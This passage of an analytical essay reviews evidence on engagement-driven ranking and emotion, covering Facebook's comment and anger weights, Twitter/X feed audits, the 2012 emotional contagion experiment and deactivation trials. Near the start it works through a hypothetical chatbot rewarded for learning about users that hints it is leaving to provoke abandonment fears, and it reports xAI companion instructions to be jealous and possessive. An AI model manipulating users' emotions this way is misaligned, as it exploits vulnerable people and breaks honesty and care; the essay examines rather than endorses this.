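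The cancelling does not discourage provocation. Suppose the chatbot is trying to learn whether a user fears abandonment, and starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. If it asks about the user's weekend, 60% of people will answer in the way typical of their type, and the probability it gives to the user's true type will rise on average to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it hints that it might be leaving, 90% will react in the typical way, and the probability will rise on average to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chatbot therefore earns an average of 0.32 for the hint and 0.02 for the question about the weekend.

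The hint would get the highest reward only if no kinder approach worked as well. A direct, gentle question might reveal just as much, and a hurtful remark should reduce the chatbot's other reward, the one for a good conversation. If developers gave the curiosity term a weight of 0.1, the hint's advantage over small talk would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03, and any larger penalty for unkindness would outweigh it. But people may rate a dramatic conversation highly, and then both rewards would encourage the hint. Nobody's feelings were at stake in the experiments of Wan and colleagues, so the results can't show how often this would happen.

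A chatbot might also stop asking questions once it can predict a user well, because the curiosity term then gives almost no reward for further attention. Alexander's contented rats lost their scientists' attention in much the same way. Stopping protects the user's time, but someone who had come to enjoy the questions might feel that a friend had grown bored of them.

Developers of real products also have no way to know a user's true type. They could use a questionnaire instead, but the chatbot might already have influenced the user's answers. They could reward certainty, which doesn't require a correct answer, but that reward led the teacher to steer the student.

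Some later designs leave the second problem in place and limit curiosity in other ways. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a health-coaching chatbot that gets a small bonus for becoming less uncertain about a user's health literacy and confidence. The formula rewards every fall in uncertainty but doesn't penalise a rise, so rises no longer cancel out falls. If entropy went from 1 bit to 0.5, back to 1 and down to 0.5 again, the chatbot would receive 1.0 for a net improvement of 0.5. In the simulator, however, the bonus applied only to the first two turns, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, which leaves little opportunity to exploit this. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that favours replies expected to reduce its uncertainty about the user, and adjusts how it chooses replies as it becomes more familiar with that user.

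### What xAI has released

Musk still describes xAI's mission as understanding the universe. When Patel asked how the company would make Grok truth-seeking, Musk talked about sound axioms, testing inventions against physics and building tools to trace a model's mistakes. None of these would reward Grok for learning about a user, and the company's best-known products for personal conversation take a different approach.

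In July 2025 xAI launched two animated companions for paying users. Euronews (2025) described Ani, an anime girlfriend who would undress to her underwear on command, and Bad Rudy, a red panda who insulted people. Musk said a male companion called Valentine would follow. He foresaw strong emotional effects and intended at least one of them. In August he posted that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", meaning it would overwhelm the part of the brain involved in emotion. According to Futurism, he also predicted that AI would raise the birth rate and said, "we're gonna program it that way".

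A Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported in February 2026 that Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. Two people with knowledge of the meetings described it to the reporters. The newspaper also obtained the written instructions for the companion chatbots. Ani was to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous and possessive. Another companion was to "toss in a fun question" or a random story if the conversation stalled. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

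Tests by the children's media charity Common Sense Media suggest that the companions behaved much as instructed. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its staff used Grok through accounts representing teenagers. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the companions were possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends. Talking to a companion for longer raised the "relationship level", daily streaks unlocked new outfits, and push notifications prompted users to return. The charity concluded that these features create dependency, but this is a judgement about the design, because its testers observed the features without following real users to measure dependency.

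The evidence that such features attracted people is indirect. In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that adult content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic (cited in Bell, 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*). According to Herald Business, the figure came from two former employees and covered pornographic images and videos as well as role-play chats, so it isn't a measure of traffic from companions alone.

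None of this tests Musk's theory, because a written instruction to be jealous is not a reward for curiosity. But it shows that a company founded to build a curious AI also measured how much time users spent and used emotion to increase it. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has since also moved into office work. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes assistants that keep working between sessions, on jobs such as drafting emails and fixing software, and can start a task without a prompt.

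## Whether ranking by engagement favours emotional posts

In the invented example of two posts, a ranker that maximised clicks ranked the post about a shouting match above the one about repairing a tap. Counts of likes and shares can't show how often real feeds do the same. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but the evidence was correlational, and the researchers couldn't tell what the platforms' software contributed.

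An angry post can reach someone's feed because they follow angry people, or because they like those people's angrier posts best. The software may also promote the post because it is likely to draw a reaction, whether or not the user wants more like it. Critics of engagement targets object only to the last of these causes. To isolate it, researchers need to know what the user would have seen without the ranking, and whether the user wanted the posts it added.

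### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of information from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, while an overlay kept the person from reading them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the 20 or so posts in random order. For each, they reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

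Every participant rated both feeds, so differences between people in age, politics or temperament can't explain the gap between the feeds. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one.

| Difference, in SD | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

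Ranking by engagement raised the share of political posts that expressed anger to 62%, from 52% in the chronological feed of accounts people followed. Across all posts, authors in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness (0.22 SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and hostility towards their political opponents (0.24 SD).

The ranked feed increased every emotion the researchers measured. Anger rose most, but readers also felt slightly sadder (0.09 SD), more anxious (0.12 SD) and happier (0.12 SD). The researchers had predicted only the increase in happiness. They reasoned that platforms keep the rankers that bring people back, and that pleasant feelings should do this better than unpleasant ones.

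The SD here is the spread of ratings in the chronological feed. The gap of 0.27 SD describes people's reactions to single posts just after reading them. It doesn't mean that their general mood changed by that much. Readers may also misjudge an author's feelings, so the researchers had GPT-4 label the posts as well, with similar results. The ranked feed can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while the chronological one can't, so the comparison reflects the choice of accounts as well as the order of posts.

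Users slightly preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one overall, which is consistent with people spending more time on ranked feeds. For political posts, however, they preferred the chronological selection, even though the ranking algorithm had predicted that they would engage more with the posts it selected.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed for each person. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. If someone wants eight of the 20 posts, is indifferent to six and rejects six, their new feed contains the eight they want and two that the researchers picked at random from the six they were indifferent to.

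This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's feed and more happiness, both in the posts and in readers' reactions. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

Ranking posts by what people said they wanted made the feed calmer but also more of an echo chamber, because it removed many posts by political opponents. Opponents had written 16% of the political posts in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

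A small change to the method avoided much of this drawback. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, hostile posts became much rarer and readers didn't see more of their own side. In the example, the two posts from the middle group would be ones without insults. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter for engagement, so they may have had few civil posts from opponents to offer. A platform has far more posts to choose from. The analysis was exploratory, and it can't show whether people would have kept coming back to the resulting feed, because nobody used it.

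### Values and replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model trained on human judgements identified the same values in posts. The estimates cover only posts from accounts the user followed.

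The researchers compared the order in which each user placed the values with the order of those values in posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between users' own values and the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 between users' values and the values that the ranking amplified. People tend to follow accounts that share their values, while the ranking slightly favours values they consider less important. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

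Replies may explain some of this. Users' values matched the posts they liked and reposted fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but had almost no correlation with the posts they replied to (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but X's 2023 weights counted each reply as 27 likes. If every other interaction counted as one like, 100 interactions would produce 184 points from replies (6.8 × 27) and 93 from everything else. If someone replies mainly to argue, the feed could therefore show them more posts they would argue with.

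The evidence for that loop is thin. The researchers could analyse 961 interactions from 149 people, and if the 6.8% applies to these, only about 65 were replies. They also note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. They measured values, not emotions. The ranking favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts that expressed caring or concern for nature, but a post about tradition can be calm. Stanford University's summary of the research is titled *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, although the researchers did not measure outrage.

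In a companion project, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues re-ranked feeds by values that users chose. The new order had almost no relation to the engagement order (average rank correlation 0.06). This confirms that the two targets differ, but not that engagement is the worse one, since sorting posts by length might also give a correlation near zero. Epstein warns that feeds built on stated values could do little more than echo people's tastes, a drawback that Milli and colleagues also found.

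### What happens when toxic posts disappear

An audit can show that a ranker selects angry posts, but not that those posts hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks, then hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that about three in ten raters would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to put people off a discussion.

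The extension hid 7% of what this group would have seen in the browser, and the average toxicity score of the rest was 73% lower than in the control group. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. An index of nine kinds of activity, including time, clicks, posts and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own writing also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension hid nothing they wrote.

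Toxic posts seem to hold some attention, but people kept up most of their activity when most of these posts were hidden. The 9% may also partly reflect having less to read, because 7% of the feed was hidden while the control group had nothing hidden. A better control group would have had the same number of harmless posts hidden.

The researchers reply that an earlier experiment on Facebook showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources without reducing the time they spent, so interfering with an optimised feed doesn't always reduce engagement. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that removed no posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. Negative words in headlines on the website Upworthy had a similar effect.

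The survey also asked people how much money they would need to read similar posts in future, to test whether they wanted what they clicked on. They seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They asked for no more money to read a post with swearing than a milder version, and they found the swearing more entertaining. A toxicity score combines hate and swearing, so a ranker that penalised toxicity would remove some posts that people enjoy.

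Abandoning personalised ranking altogether has much larger effects. In an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2024) replaced the ranked feed with random posts for a randomly chosen group. That group saw 27% less content attacking minorities and used the platform 35% less. A random feed also stops selecting the music and jokes each user likes, so the 35% doesn't measure the pull of hateful posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a later version of the paper, attributes the fall in toxic sharing more to people viewing fewer posts than to a change in how readily they shared toxic ones.

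### Facebook's points for comments and anger

These researchers all studied how users respond to existing posts. A ranking can also change which posts people write, and the fullest record of this comes from Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes many of them.

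By late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that they might eventually leave. In little more than a month, the company developed a metric it called "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the main weights at launch:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, or for resharing a post without adding text
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, meaning one with about five different words or more

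Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. But Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the document doesn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments.

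Suppose friends give a photo of a new baby 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments. If friends' interactions count in full, the photo scores 100 + 50 + 150 = 300. A taunt about a local election gets 20 likes, 30 "angry" reactions and 20 significant comments, so it scores 20 + 150 + 600 = 770 before the adjustment for closeness. If the people arguing are all strangers, the adjustment cuts the taunt's score to 231 and it ranks below the photo. If they are members of the same group, the score falls only to 385 and the taunt still ranks above the photo.

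*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes surveys from the summer of 2018 in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. According to a staff memo from that November, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an equal split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported an independent analysis of Polish parties' posts, which found that negative messages were more likely to attract many shares after 2018, whereas a mix had done well before.

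Parties and publishers have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices or their lost traffic. Facebook also changed the ranking for nearly everyone, so no similar group of parties remained under the old system for comparison. Polish politics might have turned nastier anyway. Still, parties in several countries made the same complaint, which is what one would expect from the weights.

Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes, and the angry emoji received the most publicity. Before this weighting took effect, an employee asked whether it would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

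Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook later cut every emoji reaction to four points in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September it reduced "angry" to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to two, and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity did not fall.

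The interventions differed, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 9% drop in the browser experiment. Facebook stopped treating anger as a reason to promote a post, while the extension removed toxic posts and comments. Removing a boost may reduce engagement much less than removing the content. It also leaves the other incentives in place. In the example, the taunt that starts a quarrel inside a group would still score 0.5 × (20 + 600) = 310, just ahead of the post about the baby, because comments earn most of the points.

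Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the newspaper singled out anger when all the new emojis had the same weight. Usage figures partly support this. In 2020 people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights love added about 26 times as many points in total. Angry reactions still mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts. Oremus himself, whom Poynter quotes, did not think Facebook had set out to increase anger for profit. He thought that an arbitrary early choice had become the status quo, and that staff who wanted to change it had to prove it did harm.

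Facebook defended the 2018 change as a way to encourage conversations between friends and family, which it considered better for people's wellbeing. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The accusation in the memos was much narrower, that the formula rewarded angry posts. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, made the stronger point that selective quotation can make a hard trade-off look like a refusal to act. For at least one proposal, though, the documents record the trade-off. Staff wanted to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health information in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if it materially reduced the interactions metric.

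### An experiment on whole communities

Milli and colleagues had a proper comparison but saw only ten posts per feed at one moment, while Facebook's staff watched creators adapt over years without a comparison. To study that adaptation with a proper comparison, a platform would need to assign different rankings to whole communities, such as regions or language groups, instead of to individual users.

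Ordinary A/B tests don't show how creators adapt. If a party has 100,000 followers and 1% of them get a new ranking, only 1,000 see its posts ranked differently, and the party has little reason to change what it writes. If nearly all of its followers are in a region with the new ranking, it has to adapt or lose its audience. Facebook came close to a comparison between regions in 2018, when it used a different mix of the new metric and recommended video in 11 countries. But it chose those countries because of how the metric was performing there, so they may already have differed from the rest.

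The platform could randomly assign regions to the usual engagement ranking, the same ranking with no credit for replies and comments, or a ranking based on what users say they want. The experiment would need dozens of regions, because a single election or disaster could distort the results from a few, and it would have to run for at least a year to give creators time to adjust. Each month, researchers would measure the emotion in the posts people write and in the posts the feed shows. They would also ask a sample of users how individual posts made them feel and, a day later, whether they were glad to have seen them. The researchers would need separate measurements to find out whether any change in users' mood or attitudes lasts.

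If critics are right, posts would grow angrier month by month under the usual weights, users would be less glad to have seen them, and removing the credit for replies would prevent much of this. If defenders are right, the regions would differ little after a year, or users under the usual weights would be at least as glad to have seen the more emotional posts.

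## Whether changing a feed changes how people feel

Readers of Twitter's ranked feed reported their anger to Milli and colleagues straight after each post, and it could have faded before they put the phone down. To learn whether a feed affects people's mood, researchers have to change the feed and then measure mood over days or weeks. In January 2012, Facebook ran what is still the most famous experiment on the subject, changing the feeds of a huge number of users, but it never asked any of them how they felt.

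### Facebook's emotion experiment

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tested for emotional contagion, in which one person's emotions shift towards those that others express. The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January and included 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer positive posts from friends, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a person loaded the feed, the software left out each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person. An omitted post could still appear on the next visit, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page.

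A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative, so hiding 10% of positive posts removed 4.68% of a person's feed, and hiding 10% of negative posts removed 2.24%. Because a shorter feed might itself change what people write, each group had its own control group, whose members had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random. The later browser experiment that hid toxic posts had no control group of this kind.

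The researchers then applied the word lists to participants' own status updates, more than 3 million in all. The table compares each group with its control group, showing changes in word use in percentage points and Cohen's d in brackets.

| Posts reduced | Positive words | Negative words | Amount written, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.001) | 96.7% |
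| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) | 99.7% |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. Kramer and colleagues argue that such small effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

That 0.001 is probably a misprint for 0.01. When two groups are of similar size, d is roughly 2t/√n, where t is the difference divided by its standard error and n is the number of people. With the paper's statistics, this formula gives the published values for the other three changes (0.02, 0.02 and 0.008), but for this one it gives 2 × 2.71/√310,044 = 0.0097. Both 0.001 and 0.01 are far below the 0.2 that Cohen called small.

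### Emotional posts and activity

Facebook also ran the experiment to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. They were, in the sense that people wrote less when their feeds contained fewer of them. The control groups had just as many posts removed from their feeds, so a shorter feed can't explain the difference.

Hiding positive posts reduced writing by 3.3% and hiding negative posts reduced it by 0.3%, an elevenfold difference, although positive posts were only about twice as common. A company that wanted people to write more would have had reason to keep the positive posts, which doesn't fit the simple claim that engagement targets always favour misery. But the result covers only people's own status updates, not comments, clicks or time spent, so it wouldn't capture the effect of an angry post that drew a hundred comments without prompting anyone to write an update. The negative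 word count also combines anger with sadness.

### What the word counts can show

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", for two main reasons. First, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and merely copying friends' wording would explain only the drop in positive words. Second, if friends' happiness made people feel left out, hiding happy posts should have cheered them up, but their writing became less positive.

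Both arguments assume that the words reflect feelings. Yarkoni objected that someone may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The fall in writing strengthens his objection, because leaving out a cheerful post also raises the share of negative words. Suppose a person would normally write 1,000 words, 36 of them positive and 16 negative, as in the experiment's overall averages. The person skips one cheerful update of 33 words, two of them positive. Of the remaining 967 words, 3.5% are positive and 1.65% are negative. Without any extra negative words, the positive share has fallen by about 0.08 percentage points and the negative share has risen by about 0.05, close to the published changes of 0.10 and 0.04.

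The researchers used percentages because people were writing less, but percentages don't remove this problem. When Facebook hid negative posts, a slightly larger share of what people wrote was positive. Skipped updates can't explain that result, because these people wrote almost as much as their control group. They may have felt better, or they may have felt freer to share good news when their friends seemed happier.

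Word lists also misclassify individual posts. Facebook's rule would count "I am not happy" as positive. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, used more elaborate software that handles negation, but they warn that it still misses sarcasm. In earlier tests on MySpace, the software recognised positive emotion with 61% accuracy and negative emotion with 73%. Random mistakes like these affect both groups equally and tend to make a real effect look smaller. Tact is a more serious problem because it could produce the measured effect without any change in mood.

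### Consent and the journal's expression of concern

The participants did not know they were in an experiment. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

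After an outcry from researchers and the press, the journal's editor published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in July 2014 (Verma, 2014). Verma defended the decision to publish the study but wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the American rules that require both.

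*Emotional Contagion*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports a worry that the criticism unintentionally led companies to stop talking about such experiments while they kept running them. It also suggests the debate may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook.

Consent affects the quality of a study's evidence as well as its ethics. A questionnaire about mood would have revealed to people that they were being studied. The later experiments on leaving or re-ranking feeds recruited volunteers, so the researchers could ask them how they felt. However, people who agree to take part may differ from other users.

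### Rainfall as a check

Researchers can look for emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed, but then they struggle to separate influence from shared experience. Ferrara and Yang followed 3,800 Twitter users for a week in September 2014. In the hour before a user posted something negative, 21.6% of the posts from accounts they followed were negative, compared with a baseline of 17.3%. Those posts might have affected the user's mood, or everyone might have been reacting to the same event, such as their football team losing.

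*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to get around this, because gloomy posts can't change the weather. If rain in Seattle makes people there write gloomier posts, and their friends in dry Phoenix then do the same, the friends are probably responding to the posts. The researchers compared 1,180 days of status updates from Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities with local weather records. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. They then measured the effect on friends in cities where it was not raining.

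Each additional positive post led the poster's friends to write 1.75 more positive posts in total, and each additional negative post led them to write 1.29 more negative ones. Divided among 200 friends, 1.75 posts would be less than a hundredth of a post each, so the result is compatible with the tiny effects in Facebook's experiment. The researchers estimated that a rainy day in New York produced 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and about 700 elsewhere.

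Two checks support the method. Rain on one day had no effect on friends' posts the day before, as expected if the method works. The results also barely changed when the researchers allowed for posts about the weather, so people were not just passing on complaints about the rain.

The study is good evidence that emotional language spreads between friends. But it is only a partly independent check on Facebook's experiment, because it used the same kind of word counts and Kramer co-wrote both papers. A friend in Phoenix who holds back a holiday photo out of sympathy would look the same in the data as a friend who has become sad.

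### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Taking someone's feed away is a much larger change. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. About a quarter could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only. Offering both groups money to leave meant that everyone saw themselves as part of the same sort of study, and that any difference between the groups came from the extra five weeks.

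Shortly after the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it did not meet the researchers' own threshold after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

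If an SD is 20 points on a mood scale of 0 to 100, 0.060 SD is 1.2 points. On the survey's own scale, the average improvement across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments for wellbeing, such as mindfulness courses, improve it by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Participants who went back after a week felt 0.07–0.09 SD worse around the election than before it, and leaving offset more than half of that decline.

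The effects may differ between groups of users. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people over 35. The researchers chose these comparisons after planning the main analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm them, though the result for young women matches an existing worry about Instagram.

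Seven smaller trials of at least a week away from social media found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. One of them, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), took place during the 2022 French presidential election. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly well established, even if the earlier trials overestimated its size. The timing of the 2020 survey may have lowered its estimates. People got their accounts back on 4 November but could answer as late as 18 November, when they had already had Facebook or Instagram back for two of the "past four weeks" the survey asked about.

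None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking. People who leave Facebook lose its algorithm, but they also lose their groups, their friends' news and the notifications. Tracking data from some participants showed that leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, and that other apps took up all the time people had spent on Instagram. The 0.060 SD is therefore the difference between using Facebook and spending that time partly on other apps and partly offline. If those apps also rank posts by engagement, an emotional effect that they share with Facebook would not show up. The harm from ranking could also be larger than 0.060 SD, because friendships on Facebook could make people happier and offset part of it.

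### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, left people on the platform but changed how many hostile political posts they saw. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight kinds of political hostility, such as support for violence or contempt for supporters of the other party. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added them to others' for a week.

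A short questionnaire occasionally appeared among the posts and asked users how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness than their control group. People who saw extra hostile posts reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness than theirs. Calm and excitement did not change. If answers had a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, a 5-point difference would be 0.25 SD, several times the effect of leaving Facebook.

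The two measurements are hard to compare because people answered the questionnaire on X while scrolling, whereas the question at the end of the experiment was about how often they had felt these emotions on social media over the past week. When the extension added a hostile post, the questionnaire appeared in the next available position, so people were probably reacting to what they had just read. That would explain why a 23% increase in exposure to hostile posts had as much effect as a 91% reduction. The researchers found no significant difference in the answers at the end of the experiment and concluded that the effects were probably short-lived. A question with five possible answers may also be too coarse to detect a small change. In its summary, Stanford University (2025) says that moving hostile posts down reduced anger and sadness, but doesn't specify that this applied to the moment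 of reading.

Changes in feelings about political opponents lasted slightly longer. After the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

These participants had more political feeds than most people. The researchers recruited only users whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about 32% of the posts participants saw before the intervention were about politics or social issues. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also noted that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of an election. Outside an election, or in less political feeds, there would be less hostility for an intervention to change.

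The experiment also tested the effect of hostile posts, so it bears only indirectly on the effect of an engagement target. The preprint found that people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. It found no significant change in time spent or likes when the extension moved hostile posts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, however, the published version found that people whose feeds showed less hostility spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. A platform could therefore reduce its users' anger somewhat while losing a little activity, but an engagement target gives it no reason to do so.

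### Turning the ranking off and on

The most direct test is to replace a platform's ranking with a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 election, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

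Neither their political attitudes nor their affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) changed significantly. Cunningham (2023) puts the effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 SD in this and two related experiments on Facebook's feed. He adds that small effects on individuals are consistent with a large effect on society, because the experiments changed only a few people's feeds. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts by friends and politicians who were writing for the algorithm, which is also Milli and colleagues' main reservation.

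Attitudes are different from emotions, so the experiment gives little evidence either way about mood. Affective polarisation comes closest to an emotion because it is a feeling about a group of people, but someone can detest the other party and still be cheerful all week.

It also took people off a ranking they had been using for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment turned the algorithm on for some people, turned it off for others, and changed nothing for the rest.

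Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president unfavourably. Switching it off did not move views back. Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either case.

The researchers found that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. This likely explains the asymmetry, because those accounts would remain in a chronological feed after the user switched the algorithm off. Alternatively, the minority who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from other users in some way the researchers couldn't observe. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more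 conservative political positions* (2026), thinks such shifts may be a by-product of ranking for attention.

The experiment's index of low wellbeing rose by 0.033 SD when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.010 SD when they switched it off, and either change could easily be due to chance. The published probabilities imply a 95% range of roughly −0.04 to +0.10 SD for switching on and −0.03 to +0.05 SD for switching off. A large effect on average wellbeing over seven weeks is therefore unlikely, but switching the algorithm on could still have lowered wellbeing by as much as leaving Facebook raised it. One reason for a small effect may be that the ranking added entertainment as well as politics. Entertainment accounts produced 52% of the posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one.

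Because of this asymmetry, researchers should be cautious in interpreting any experiment that removes something from long-standing users. If a ranked feed has led someone to follow a dozen accounts that make them anxious, a chronological feed will keep showing those accounts, so switching the ranking off would not change their mood or reveal the harm. So far this is only a possibility for emotions, because Gauthier and colleagues found the asymmetry in political views but not in wellbeing.

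### Comparing the effects

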